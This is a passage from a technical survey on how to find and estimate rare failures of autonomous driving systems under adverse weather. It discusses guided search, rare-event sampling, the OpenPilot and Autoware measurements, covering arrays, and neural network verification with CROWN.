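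Even if the weather caused all 46, this condition would not count as critical at the earlier threshold of t = 0.2. That is surprising because the weather was heavy and the test used moments that were already risky. Naziri and Stocco observed that both systems, unlike TACTIC's steering networks, slowed down in these conditions. The result suggests that a weather setting can look extreme without making a modern system fail in most scenes, though one setting cannot show how large the failure region is.

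### When guidance fails

Sometimes the score that guides a search stays flat until a failure occurs. MORLOT's reward for breaking a traffic rule is zero until the car breaks one, so a car that nearly ran a red light scores the same as one that stopped comfortably. Weather could produce the same problem. Suppose thicker fog has no effect on a car's driving until density reaches 95 on a scale of 100, when the detector loses the road. A search that starts at 40 gets the same score at 50 and 60, so the scores don't guide it towards 95. Failures could then be rare, and a guided search could still do no better than random testing at finding them.

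A score can also guide a search away from failures. On the left turn, Giamattei and colleagues' deep Q-network learned to steer the car in front closer to TransFuser, which raised the reward at every step but seldom caused a crash. Random steering mostly cancelled out, so the car in front went straight on, hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and stopped in TransFuser's way. On the right turn, moving closer did cause collisions. Whether the guidance helped depended on where the obstacles were.

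Chance events in the simulator mislead a guided search. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 harmless conditions once each, and a timing problem between the simulator and the driving software causes a crash in 2 percent of runs. The search records about 20 failures and then tests similar conditions, which are also harmless. Repeating each failed test five times would show that nearly all of the failures happened by chance, but it would take about 100 runs that could have tested other conditions.

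Most searches also rely on the assumption that a system which passes a hard test will pass easier ones of the same kind. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the eight open driving systems tested were not this consistent. If this applies to weather too, a system might pass in dense fog and fail in moderate fog, and a search that moved steadily towards denser fog could miss the failure.

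A successful search may find the same failure over and over. Li, Sifakis and colleagues describe a set of 330 tests from a tool called DoppelTest, of which 52 ended in accidents. Only four were distinct, and the other 48 repeated them with changes to objects that didn't affect the tested car's driving. Lu and colleagues found that a version of DeepQTest that rewards jerky driving caused fewer collisions than the other versions but generated more varied scenarios. A high failure count can therefore come from one easily repeated crash, and is a poor measure of how many separate failure regions exist.

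### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Many generated tests may be impossible to pass. Li, Sifakis and colleagues object that testing tools often let other vehicles cut in suddenly or ignore traffic rules, which can leave the tested car with no safe action. They collected results from earlier analyses of who was responsible:

| Source of the tests | Accidents | Not the tested car's fault |
|---|---|---|
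| Random starting positions, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 |
| CARLA Leaderboard, random starting positions | 104 | 25 |
| Other cars controlled by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 5.9 to 36.7% |

The objection is serious for comparisons of testing methods, since a search that controls traffic can record more accidents by driving other cars into the tested one. For AV-Fuzzer, removing the accidents that were not the tested car's fault would cut the count from 192 to 41. Random tests can also produce such accidents, as the first row shows, so removing them will not always favour random testing.

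One reply is to prove that each test has a safe solution, either by running a second driving program on it or by using a mathematical solver to look for a safe path. Li, Sifakis and colleagues point out that using a second program may discard hard but fair tests, because that program may be too limited to pass them. Another method, which Giamattei and colleagues credit to Calò and colleagues, searches first for a collision and then for different settings of the same driving system that would have avoided it.

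Li, Sifakis and colleagues prefer tests in which the tested car has to give way and everyone else obeys the rules. A crash is then much easier to blame on the tested car, provided the test gives it enough room to react at the start. These tests work well for junctions and merging, but they exclude other drivers' mistakes, which real cars also have to deal with.

The objection applies less to weather. A driving system that controls its own speed can usually slow down in fog or rain, so bad weather by itself seldom removes every safe action. Weather that changes too fast is an exception. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If a tester suddenly cuts visibility to 50 metres, the car can't stop before hitting an obstacle just beyond that distance. A limit on how fast fog can thicken, like the one in *DeepQTest*, would rule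 out most tests of this kind.

Tests can also be too easy. Li, Sifakis and colleagues describe a car that joins a main road at constant speed without paying any attention to an approaching vehicle. If both travel at the same speed, they collide only when their distances from the merging point differ by no more than 10 metres. Suppose a tester draws both distances at random between 0 and 200 metres. The chance of a collision is then

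1 − (190/200)² ≈ 0.10,

so a car that never looks passes 90 percent of the tests. Failures are fairly rare here because the two cars seldom meet, although the driving is terrible. Fog that covers the whole route affects every moment of a test, so it is less likely to let a bad system pass in this way.

### When simulators disagree

A failure may also come from the simulator rather than the driving system. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) reports tests of three lane-keeping systems in three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. On one 70-metre road with three curves, the same system kept its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and Donkey.

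Sorokin and colleagues searched for roads that made each system leave its lane, then repeated some of the failures five times in each simulator that the search had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time. On average, 47 percent of the failures from searches in a single simulator were valid, compared with 70 percent when the search used two simulators together and favoured roads on which the two agreed.

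The second figure is higher partly because failures from a pair of simulators had already occurred in two of the three simulators and had to be confirmed in only one more. The benefit also varied greatly between driving systems. With BeamNG and Donkey as the pair, 99 percent of the failures were valid for DAVE-2, the design behind two of TACTIC's networks, but only about 25 percent were valid for a system that also plans a path.

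If this happened in a study of how rare failures are, about half the failures found in one simulator could fail to appear in others, lowering the measured failure fraction. A simulator can also miss failures that others would reveal, which would make the measured fraction too low.

Sorokin and colleagues used sunny weather throughout, so the disagreement they measured between simulators comes from differences in physics, graphics and timing on the same kind of road. Fog and rain could increase the disagreement because each simulator renders them differently, and a fog setting of 60 percent may not give the same visibility in two programs. To compare weather failures, a tester would first have to set the same visibility in metres in each simulator.

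## Estimating how probable failure is

A search can make a driving system crash in nearly every test even if the system hardly ever crashes otherwise. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a commercial self-driving truck as another vehicle cut into its lane. They added errors to the truck's perception of the other vehicle's position. When they drew these errors from an assumed noise distribution, 2,000 runs produced no collisions. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to choose errors that lead to a crash, produced collisions in 94.6 percent of 300 runs.

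The 94.6 percent is a result of the search and doesn't measure how likely the truck is to fail. A collision proves only that the probability of failure, p, is above zero. The 2,000 runs without a collision put p below about 0.15 percent with 95 percent confidence, so it could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Many studies, including *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), still measure success by the number of failures found. Li, Sifakis and colleagues object that some papers report failure rates without statistical evidence that these reflect real-world outcomes.

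Rare-event methods also make failures common in the simulator, but they track the increase and correct for it. When traffic varies along with the weather, they estimate the chance that a random test fails, which is the average of the error share e(c) over all conditions. This average limits the share of conditions that are critical but is not equal to it.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws tests from a distribution q that favours failures, then gives each failure a weight that cancels the favour. If d(x) is the density of test x under the original distribution, the estimate from n tests is

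p̂ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) · d(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I(x) is 1 if test x fails and 0 if it passes. A failure that q makes 50 times as likely counts as a fiftieth of a failure.

Take the earlier system that fails only when four independent factors are all in their worst tenth, so that p = 0.0001. A tester who doesn't know p but suspects bad weather could draw each factor from its worst tenth half of the time. All four then land there in 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent, of tests, and each failure has a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁴ = 0.0016. If 96 of 1,500 tests fail, the estimate is

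p̂ = 96 × 0.0016 / 1,500 = 0.0001024.

Its standard error is about 10 percent. Plain sampling would need 999,900 tests to be as accurate.

The best q would draw only failures, each in proportion to its original density. Every weight would then equal p, so a single test would give the exact answer. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that nobody can build this distribution because doing so requires p, the number the tester is trying to find.

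The cross-entropy method approximates it in rounds. The tester chooses a simple family of distributions, often Gaussians, and draws a first batch of tests. The tester then fits a new distribution from that family to the tests that came closest to failing, and draws the next batch from it. The cut-off for "closest" becomes stricter each round until it reaches actual failure. The result depends heavily on whether the chosen family can match the shape of the failure region. A single Gaussian has one centre, so it suits one compact region much better than two distant ones.

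### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Subset simulation, also known as multilevel splitting, doesn't need a q. It treats a rare failure as the last of several steps, none of them rare. Suppose that in a tenth of random drives the car comes within three seconds of a collision. In a tenth of those it comes within two seconds, in a tenth of those within one second, and in a tenth of those it crashes. The chance of a crash is then

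p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

and the tester only ever has to estimate probabilities of about 0.1. In practice, the tester lets the results set the levels:

1. Simulate 1,000 random drives and rank them by how close they came to a collision.
2. Keep the worst 100. The mildest of these sets the first level.
3. Copy them until there are 1,000 drives again, and make small random changes to each copy. Reject any change that takes a drive back above the level, and accept the others at rates that keep likely conditions likelier than unlikely ones.
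4. Rank the new drives, keep the worst 100, and repeat until the level reaches a crash.

If the drives at each level were independent, 3,600 per level, or 14,400 in all, would be enough to estimate p to within 10 percent. Copies of the same drive resemble each other, so more are needed. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of roughly 100,000 samples for a probability of 0.00001, compared with 10 million for plain sampling. The advantage over plain sampling grows as failures become rarer, because a failure ten times as rare adds one more level instead of multiplying the number of tests by ten.

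Like guided search, splitting needs a score that changes before the system fails. If the score doesn't change until failure, the 100 drives ranked worst in the first round may be no closer to failure than the rest.

### A direct measurement: OpenPilot

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied these methods to OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance software for highways. Unlike the steering networks in TACTIC's experiments, OpenPilot was in everyday use. Drivers had installed it in more than 4,500 vehicles and driven over 10 million miles with it.

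Each simulation in CARLA put OpenPilot on a one-kilometre stretch of road with five other vehicles for up to ten seconds. A random draw consisted of 426 numbers. Of these, 404 set the behaviour of a neural network that imitates human drivers and controls the other vehicles, and 18 set the starting positions and speeds of all six vehicles. The last four described the weather:

- The height of the sun was uniform between 0 and 90 degrees.
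- Standing water was uniform between 0 and 50 on CARLA's scale.
- Cloudiness was between 0 and 30 half of the time and between 60 and 100 the other half.
- Rain was equal to cloudiness when cloudiness was at least 70, and otherwise zero.

Norden and colleagues counted a simulation as a failure if the car came within 0.1 seconds of a collision, assuming the vehicles kept their current speeds. This includes crashes and some extreme near misses. About one simulation in 10,000 failed. The vehicles averaged roughly 20 metres per second, so a ten-second simulation covers about 200 metres, and the failure rate is about one failure per 1,250 miles.

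This result also limits the share of critical conditions. If e(c) averages 0.0001, conditions with e(c) above 0.2 can fill at most

0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005,

or 0.05 percent, of the assumed weather, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.0001. That supports the conjecture for a system in real use, but only for appalling conditions. A car that failed in a fifth of its ten-second drives would fail about once every kilometre. At t = 0.001, which is one failure every 200 kilometres, the limit is 10 percent, so the measurement leaves room for a fairly large failure region.

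### How much the rare-event methods saved

Norden and colleagues started with multilevel splitting, using 450 simulations in the first round. At the 0.1-second threshold, it reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten compared with plain sampling using the same number of simulations. Plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than about one in 1,000.

They then used the failures found by splitting to train a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution. The flow can also calculate each sample's probability density, which is needed for the importance sampling weights. It generated about 1,000 times as many very dangerous events as plain sampling, and the estimate had about a hundredth of the variance, so plain sampling would need about 100 times as many simulations for the same accuracy. This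 comparison includes the simulations used for splitting.

The team checked this probability by estimating it again from about 160,000 plain simulations. If one simulation in 10,000 fails, the 160,000 would include only about 16 failures, so this second estimate has a standard error of about 25 percent of its value.

### Sun glare and rain

To see how the failures differed, Norden and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. The failures formed four clusters. They varied most in weather, from sunshine to rain, and second most in the difference in speed between the vehicles, which separated glancing collisions from hard ones.

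Low-level software output from one crash shows that OpenPilot located the car ahead with little uncertainty until direct sunlight blinded the camera. The perception software correctly became very uncertain about the car's position, but its best estimate of that position also moved forward. The planning software did not allow enough for the uncertainty and accelerated into the car. Neither part failed completely, so a test of the vision network alone could have missed the problem. In another crash, heavy rain led OpenPilot to misjudge the lane boundaries. Under the assumed distribution, the median likelihood of a failure due to rain was twice the median for sunlight.

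These cases are good evidence that weather can cause failures. The clusters are weaker evidence, because rain in the simulations was either absent or at least 70 out of 100. Even a random set of successful drives would therefore divide into wet and dry ones. Running the same analysis on successful drives would show how much of the clustering is specific to failures.

Some of the simulated crashes might also not happen on real roads. Most cars with OpenPilot have radar, which helps them detect vehicles when the camera can't, but CARLA had no radar model at the time.

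### Newer systems

The most recent measurement of this kind does not cover bad weather. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software meant to drive without human supervision in a limited domain. They estimated that it crashed 0.00301 times per mile, or once every 332 miles, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. That is about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan.

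The companion paper, *Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), explains how they applied importance sampling to traffic. At each risky moment, the simulator picks the vehicle most likely to collide with the tested car and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights at each step k,

w = Π P(uₖ | sₖ) / q(uₖ | sₖ),

where uₖ is what the other vehicles do in situation sₖ, P is its natural probability and q is its probability in the test. A crash that follows three manoeuvres, each made 100 times as likely, counts as a millionth of a crash. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports about 3,500 test drives over 936 hours of computing.

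The test covered only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, at up to 30 miles an hour. Autoware crashed even without fog or rain, but the test did not measure how much worse it would do in them. The result also can't be used to rank Autoware against OpenPilot, because Autoware's figure is for crashes on city streets, while OpenPilot's one in 1,250 miles includes near misses on a highway.

Liu and colleagues choose risky moments by estimating the chance of a crash from a model of human driving, so the simulator may not select situations that are easy for people but hard for Autoware. Failures in those situations would still occur at their natural rate, which could be too low for any to appear in a few thousand drives.

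### Diffusion models that generate failures

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models to generate failures directly. For the intersection simulations described earlier, their models generated sequences of errors in the car's measurements of the other vehicle. Training started with random sequences. In each round, the researchers kept the sequences that brought the two vehicles closest together, trained the model on them, and used it to generate new ones meant to bring the vehicles even closer.

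The comparison with the cross-entropy method shows how often each method's sequences led to a collision. Coverage measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the variety among real failures a method reproduces.

| Other vehicle comes from | Collisions, plain sampling | Collisions, cross-entropy | Collisions, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 0% | 21.34% | – | 0.80 |
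| West | 0.00217% | 0.69% | 0.94% | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| East | 0.00925% | 1.38% | 1.60% | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| North | 0.0757% | 1.30% | 0.48% | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The figure of 21.34 percent applies only to vehicles from the south, where the diffusion model produced collisions about 147,000 times as often as plain sampling. For vehicles from the north, collisions were already much more common under plain sampling, and the diffusion model produced them only about six times as often. The cross-entropy method found more collisions from the north than the diffusion model did, but they were less varied. It found none from the south, probably because the failures there were widely scattered and a single Gaussian could not match them.

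None of these failures involve weather. Wang and colleagues drew the sensor errors independently at each time step, whereas fog that hides a vehicle will usually still hide it a tenth of a second later. They also chose the amount of noise to produce a reasonable number of failures, so the collision rates under plain sampling are not estimates for any real sensor. The experiment is useful evidence about search methods, but not about how rare critical weather is.

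The diffusion model's 21.34 percent isn't an estimate of p, either. The true rate of 0.000145 percent comes from 707 million plain simulations. Calculating p from the generated failures would require the density q of each one, which is harder to get from a diffusion model than from a normalizing flow.

Warner and colleagues tried a similar diffusion sampler on the commercial truck. It caused collisions in about 3 percent of 300 runs, far fewer than adaptive stress testing, but with sensor errors that were much more likely under the assumed noise. Four of the nine collisions were unavoidable given the truck's brakes, and the planner caused the other five. Adaptive stress testing tended to repeat a single pattern of errors, which is inefficient for listing failures but far more harmful for estimating p.

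### When a sampler misses a region

Suppose a camera-based system fails both in extreme glare and in darkness. Let X be brightness, scaled to follow a standard Gaussian, with failures when X is above 4 or below −3. Then p is about 0.00138, nearly all of it from darkness. A tester who has found only the glare failures might centre q on X = 4 and run 10,000 tests. The estimate will be close to 0.000032, which is 44 times too low, but its standard error will be only about 2 percent.

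The mistake would not be visible in the results, because the chance that even one of the 10,000 tests lands in the dark region is about one in 80 million. Importance sampling is still unbiased here, meaning that the average estimate over endless repetitions is correct, but that average depends on draws that almost never occur and have weights in the hundreds of millions.

The example is a version of a theorem in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020). *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a longer paper by the team, explains that the results look just as they would if the failure region were smaller. The usual error bar measures how much the weights vary among the tests the sampler drew, so it can't account for failures the sampler never reached.

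The team also showed the problem in an experiment with two failure regions and a known failure probability. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one region and gave estimates about 50 percent too low, usually with a stated error below 5 percent. It did well with two Gaussians, but a tester seldom knows how many failure regions there are. Splitting gave estimates 30 to 40 percent too low.

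Weather seems likely to produce separate failure regions. OpenPilot failed in direct sun and in heavy rain, and a sampler that moved towards more cloud and rain would move away from the failures in direct sun. Splitting explores more widely, but it can only build on the conditions sampled in its first round. If it can reach a failure region only from conditions that make up 0.2 percent of the distribution, a first round of 450 simulations has about a 41 percent chance of including none of them.

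Testers can guard against missing a failure region by drawing a small share of the tests from the original distribution. In the brightness example, a tester could draw 1,000 of the 10,000 tests this way and include them in q, so that no weight could exceed 10. The tests would have about a 74 percent chance of including at least one failure in darkness, and a single such failure would raise the estimate from about 0.00003 to about 0.001. The error bar would also become very wide, a sign that something was missing. This works here because darkness is fairly common, but it would not reveal a missed region with a probability of one in a million.

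Arief and colleagues propose aiming for an upper limit on p instead. Their method assumes that if a system passes in some condition, it also passes in every milder one. A pass at fog density 60 and rain 40 therefore implies a pass in all conditions with less of both. The method treats every condition without an observed or implied pass as a possible failure, trains a neural network to fit a smoother boundary around these conditions, and estimates their total probability by importance sampling. If the assumption holds, the estimate should not fall far below the true p, even when the tests missed some failures.

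The assumption is doubtful for weather. Glare needs a clear sky, so adding cloud can turn a failure into a pass. Glare also gets worse as the sun sinks from 20 degrees above the horizon to 5, then becomes impossible once the sun has set. A tester could apply the method separately to glare and to rain, but would first have to know that both cause failures.

### The assumed weather

Even a perfect sampler gives the probability of failure only under the distribution the tester assumed. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search algorithm can correct for an unrealistic model of the world. Under their weather distribution, about 42 percent of simulations have heavy rain (at least 70 out of 100). Standing water is sampled independently of rain, so a simulation can have a downpour on a nearly dry road.

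Suppose heavy rain makes up only 2 percent of real driving and everything else about the distribution is right. The corrected p would be about 21 times lower if all of OpenPilot's failures happened in heavy rain, and about 1.7 times as high if none did. A tester who kept the simulations could calculate the correction without running more, by using the real frequency of rain in the weights.

This kind of correction works only for weather that the simulations covered. Norden and colleagues never varied fog or put the sun below the horizon, so no reweighting can give OpenPilot's failure rate in fog or at night.

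Warner and colleagues avoid measuring real sensor errors by treating their noise distribution as a specification. For example, the standard deviation of the error along the road is 3 metres at a distance of 100 metres ahead. They argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe as the simulations indicate. A tester could similarly choose harsh weather, but the resulting p would be an upper limit only if harsher weather were always more dangerous, and glare is again a counterexample.

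Liu and colleagues instead fitted their simulated traffic to crash records. They adjusted how often simulated drivers make mistakes, such as overlooking a nearby vehicle, until the types of crash matched those in real data. The simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Simulated weather could be checked against weather station records in a similar way, but the rarest combinations of conditions would be hard to verify. Twenty years of hourly records contain about 175,000 hours, so a combination that occurs 0.01 percent of the time would appear in about 18 of them, perhaps all during two or three storms.

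## Checking ranges and combinations instead of single points

Random sampling, guided search and rare-event methods all test one condition at a time, so they miss a failure region if no test lands in it. Two other approaches reduce this risk. Combinatorial testing uses a small set of tests that together include every pair, or every triple, of factor values. Formal verification calculates how much a network's output can change across a continuous range of conditions, including untested ones.

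### Covering every pair

Suppose a tester considers ten factors at four levels each. A full grid has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which is usually too many to simulate. But there are only 45 ways to choose two of the ten factors, and each choice has 16 pairs of levels, which makes 720 pairs. Each test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 pairs. Covering all 720 pairs therefore takes at least 720/45 = 16 tests, and a practical set has perhaps 30 because some pairs will repeat.

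Testers call such a set a covering array. Its strength, t, is the number of factors whose combinations it covers completely, so a pairwise set has strength 2. Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, give a smaller example: four factors with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine tests cover every pair. For weather, the nine tests could be these:

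| Test | Fog | Rain | Light | Standing water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | Day | None |
| 2 | None | Light | Low sun | Some |
| 3 | None | Heavy | Night | Deep |
| 4 | Light | None | Low sun | Deep |
| 5 | Light | Light | Night | None |
| 6 | Light | Heavy | Day | Some |
| 7 | Dense | None | Night | Some |
| 8 | Dense | Light | Day | Deep |
| 9 | Dense | Heavy | Low sun | None |

A system that fails whenever dense fog coincides with night will fail test 7, but one that fails only when dense fog, heavy rain and night coincide will pass all nine tests.

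With ten factors at four levels each, a failure that requires one particular pair of values fills 1/16 of the space, and a pairwise set of 30 tests is certain to hit it. Thirty random tests would have an 86 percent chance of hitting it, but on average they would leave about 104 of the 720 pairs untested. A failure that requires five particular values fills 1/1,024 of the space. The pairwise set has only about a 3 percent chance of finding it, because 30 tests include at most 30 of the 1,024 combinations of those five factors.

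### Few factors and fine levels

The guarantee is useful only if failures depend on few factors. *Autonomous Systems*, a web page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that all or nearly all failures involve at most six factors, and recommends covering every combination of five to seven. If each factor has four levels, that takes at least 1,024 tests for combinations of five factors and 16,384 for combinations of seven. As an example of a rare combination, the page describes a fatal crash in which a car in autonomous mode hit a white truck against a bright sky. The four factors are the truck's color, height and angle, and the brightness of the sky. An investigator could also include the car's speed, so the number of factors depends on how the crash is described.

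It is unclear whether the rule holds for neural networks. An ordinary program often fails because one line of code checks two or three variables wrongly. A network might fail because many mild factors each slightly reduce the contrast of a lane marking, even though no small group of them would be enough to cause the failure.

Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues hypothesize that the rule holds for driving networks. They made simple changes to frames from the Udacity test set, such as adjusting brightness, and excluded any change that moved the steering too far on its own. For one frame, 29 of 121 pairwise tests still gave inconsistent steering in the Autumn network, and 95 did in the Chauffeur network. Combinations therefore caused errors that single changes did not, but each test applied several changes together, so the errors may have needed more than two. A 2021 follow-up by Chandrasekaran,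 Patel and colleagues, *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared the method with DeepTest only by neuron coverage, which is a poor guide to failures.

A covering array, like a full grid, misses any failure that lies between its levels, so the levels must also be spaced closely enough for at least one to fall inside the failure region.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, give unusually direct evidence on both requirements. They added fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground to 7,481 street images, with nine levels for each factor. They then ran three vehicle detectors on all 4,201 settings with up to three factors, excluding those with both rain and falling snow. A detector failed in a setting if its F1 score, which penalises both missed vehicles and false detections,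 fell below 0.65.

With one factor, 5 of the 15 combinations of detector and factor included a failing setting. With two factors, 19 of 27 did, and with three, 19 of 21 did. Some of the larger combinations include a factor that causes failure on its own, so these counts don't show how many failures require two or three factors.

YOLO11s failed in 28 percent of the settings, Faster R-CNN in 46 percent and RT-DETR-L in 88 percent, so the failure regions were not small overall. However, RT-DETR-L only just met the requirement in clear weather, and the settings are harsh, with visibility of about 50 metres at the highest fog level. The results are still evidence against the conjecture if every setting counts equally.

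Nine levels per factor seem to have been fine enough for these detectors. Li, Cao and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to the results at 64 of the 729 settings in each three-factor grid, then predicted whether the detector would pass at settings between the levels. When they spread the 64 tests over a regular grid, about 1 percent of the predictions were wrong. When they chose each test to resolve as much uncertainty as possible, 0.25 percent were wrong. The few small failure regions were harder to find. In two of 190 runs, an early-stopping rule ended the search with a failure still undetected. Only six or 13 of the 729 settings failed in those grids.

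Results from outside driving are less reassuring. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer written questions about pictures, combining five kinds of image damage with five kinds of misspelling or other text change, at four strengths each. On some questions, two of the models, both from the Qwen family, passed every test with a single change and all 25 combinations at maximum strength. They still failed on 11 to 14 percent of those questions at some other combination of strengths. Passing the most severe test doesn't guarantee passing the milder ones, although the stronger text changes sometimes altered different letters from the weaker ones.

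Wan and Wang also tried pairwise covering arrays of 25 tests, which found a failure in 53 to 57 percent of the questions that had one. Testing the strongest changes first found one in 65 to 68 percent. The pairwise arrays probably did worse because they only guarantee covering every combination of two factors, while a failure can depend on four, the kind and strength of each of the two changes.

Another option is to predict accuracy under larger combinations of changes from tests of smaller ones. If a classifier gets 90 percent of images right when they are blurred, 80 percent when they are rescaled and 70 percent when their contrast changes, it should get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4 percent right under all three, provided the effects are independent. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) allowed for dependence by training a model on tests with one or two changes. The model predicted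 average accuracy under three or four changes with an error below 7 percent. But a failure region that fills 0.1 percent of the space would hardly affect the average, so this method could miss it.

### Covering arrays against search

*An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared covering arrays with guided search and random testing on two prototype emergency-braking systems. The tests varied the positions, speeds and types of up to three vehicles and two pedestrians. The guided search used a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates its best tests, and favoured tests that left little time before a collision. Klück and colleagues ran the guided search and random testing ten times each and sorted the crashes into five types by what the car hit and whether it hit a pedestrian from the front or side.

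| Method | Tests per run | Failed, system 1 | Crash types, system 1 | Failed, system 2 | Crash types, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 978 | 4.0% | 2–4 | 3.5% | 3–4 |
| Guided search | about 970 | 19.9% | 2–5 | 42.1% | 3–4 |
| Pairwise array | 978 | 3.7% | 4 | 7.9% | 5 |
| Three-way array | 21,418 | 8.6% | 5 | 8.9% | 5 |

The search found far more crashes than the pairwise array, but usually fewer types of crash, because once it found an easy way to hit the first pedestrian, it concentrated on that. The three-way array found every type, but it had about twice as many tests as all ten random runs combined.

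The covering array's size doesn't fully explain why it found crashes that random testing missed. System 2 hit the second pedestrian head-on in 286 of the 21,418 three-way tests, or 1.3 percent. At that rate, the 9,780 random tests would have included about 130 such crashes, but they included none. The covering array must therefore have included the situations that lead to this crash much more often than random drawing did.

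None of the factors was weather, and Klück and colleagues leave open what strength is needed to test driving systems. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool that found Apollo hitting pedestrians and failing to make simple right turns, adds constraints that exclude impossible combinations. In the weather table, such a constraint might rule out test 9, which has heavy rain on a road without standing water. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) uses a covering array for factors with discrete values and a guided search for continuous ones, so not every level has to be fixed in advance.

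### Proving a bound over a range

Formal verification can check a whole range of inputs without dividing it into levels. The most common method for neural networks, bound propagation, starts with that range and calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer.

Take a tiny network that receives the strength of the fog, s, from 0 to 1, and returns the resulting change in steering in degrees:

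y = 2a − 4b, where a = max(0, s) and b = max(0, s − 0.5).

The neurons a and b are ReLUs, a common type that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. The output y is 0 without fog and 2 − 2 = 0 in full fog, so a tester who tries only these two conditions sees no effect. At s = 0.5, however, the steering moves by 1 degree.

For s between 0 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1, and b between 0 and 0.5. Combining the largest a with the smallest b gives an upper bound of 2 for y, and the opposite combination gives a lower bound of −2. So the steering can't change by more than 2 degrees at any fog strength. This bound is correct but loose, because a = 1 and b = 0 never occur at the same strength.

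If the safe limit is 1.3 degrees, a bound of 2 doesn't show whether the network breaks the limit, because the bound might just be too wide. Splitting the range of s into four equal pieces and bounding each one separately lowers the overall bound to 1.5. With 16 pieces it is 1.125, which proves that the network stays within the limit at every fog strength in the range. The failure fraction within that range is therefore exactly zero, whichever way the tester measures it.

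CROWN, a widely used method, gets tighter bounds by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. Where a neuron may switch on partway through the range, CROWN encloses its output between two straight lines. With these tighter bounds, two pieces are enough for the tiny network, because y is 2s in the lower half and 2 − 2s in the upper half, and both stay between 0 and 1. An extended version, α,β-CROWN, came first among the 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The report still calls neural network verification an open problem.

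### Four steering networks on two roads

In *Testing Between the Test Cases* (September 2026), Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher applied CROWN to steering in fog, at night and in low sun. They used two CARLA roads, a highway and an arterial road with tighter corners. For each road they trained one network only in clear conditions and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks steered a simulated Tesla Model 3 from a single camera while another controller held the speed at 20 miles an hour.

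For each disturbance, Ghalan and colleagues captured a clear image and a disturbed image from exactly the same positions along the road. They then defined a family of images between the two:

x(s) = clear image + s × (disturbed image − clear image), with s from 0 to 1.

The verifier has to consider one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of independent pixels. Ghalan and colleagues split the range of s into 16 pieces at each position and calculated how far the steering could differ from its value on the clear image.

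They also needed a limit on the steering error. The lane leaves 0.668 metres on each side of the car. At speed v, with a distance L between the axles, a constant steering error Δ moves the car sideways in T seconds by

v²T²Δ / (2L).

With T = 1.85 seconds, an error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 metres. Ghalan and colleagues chose this T from highway laps in which the car began to leave its lane, and used the same value for the arterial. They compared the average error over the lap with this 0.84-degree limit, because a brief error does little harm if the car soon corrects it. They certified a network in a given condition only if no choice of strengths along the road could push that average over the limit.

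They also drove three laps in each condition at full strength:

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Passed, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed | Passed, certified | Passed, certified | Passed, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
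| Arterial, mixed | Passed, not certified | Passed, not certified | Passed, certified |

The certificates agree with the drives in 10 of the 12 cases. Each calculation took a few minutes, about as long as driving one test case.

### Failures between tested strengths

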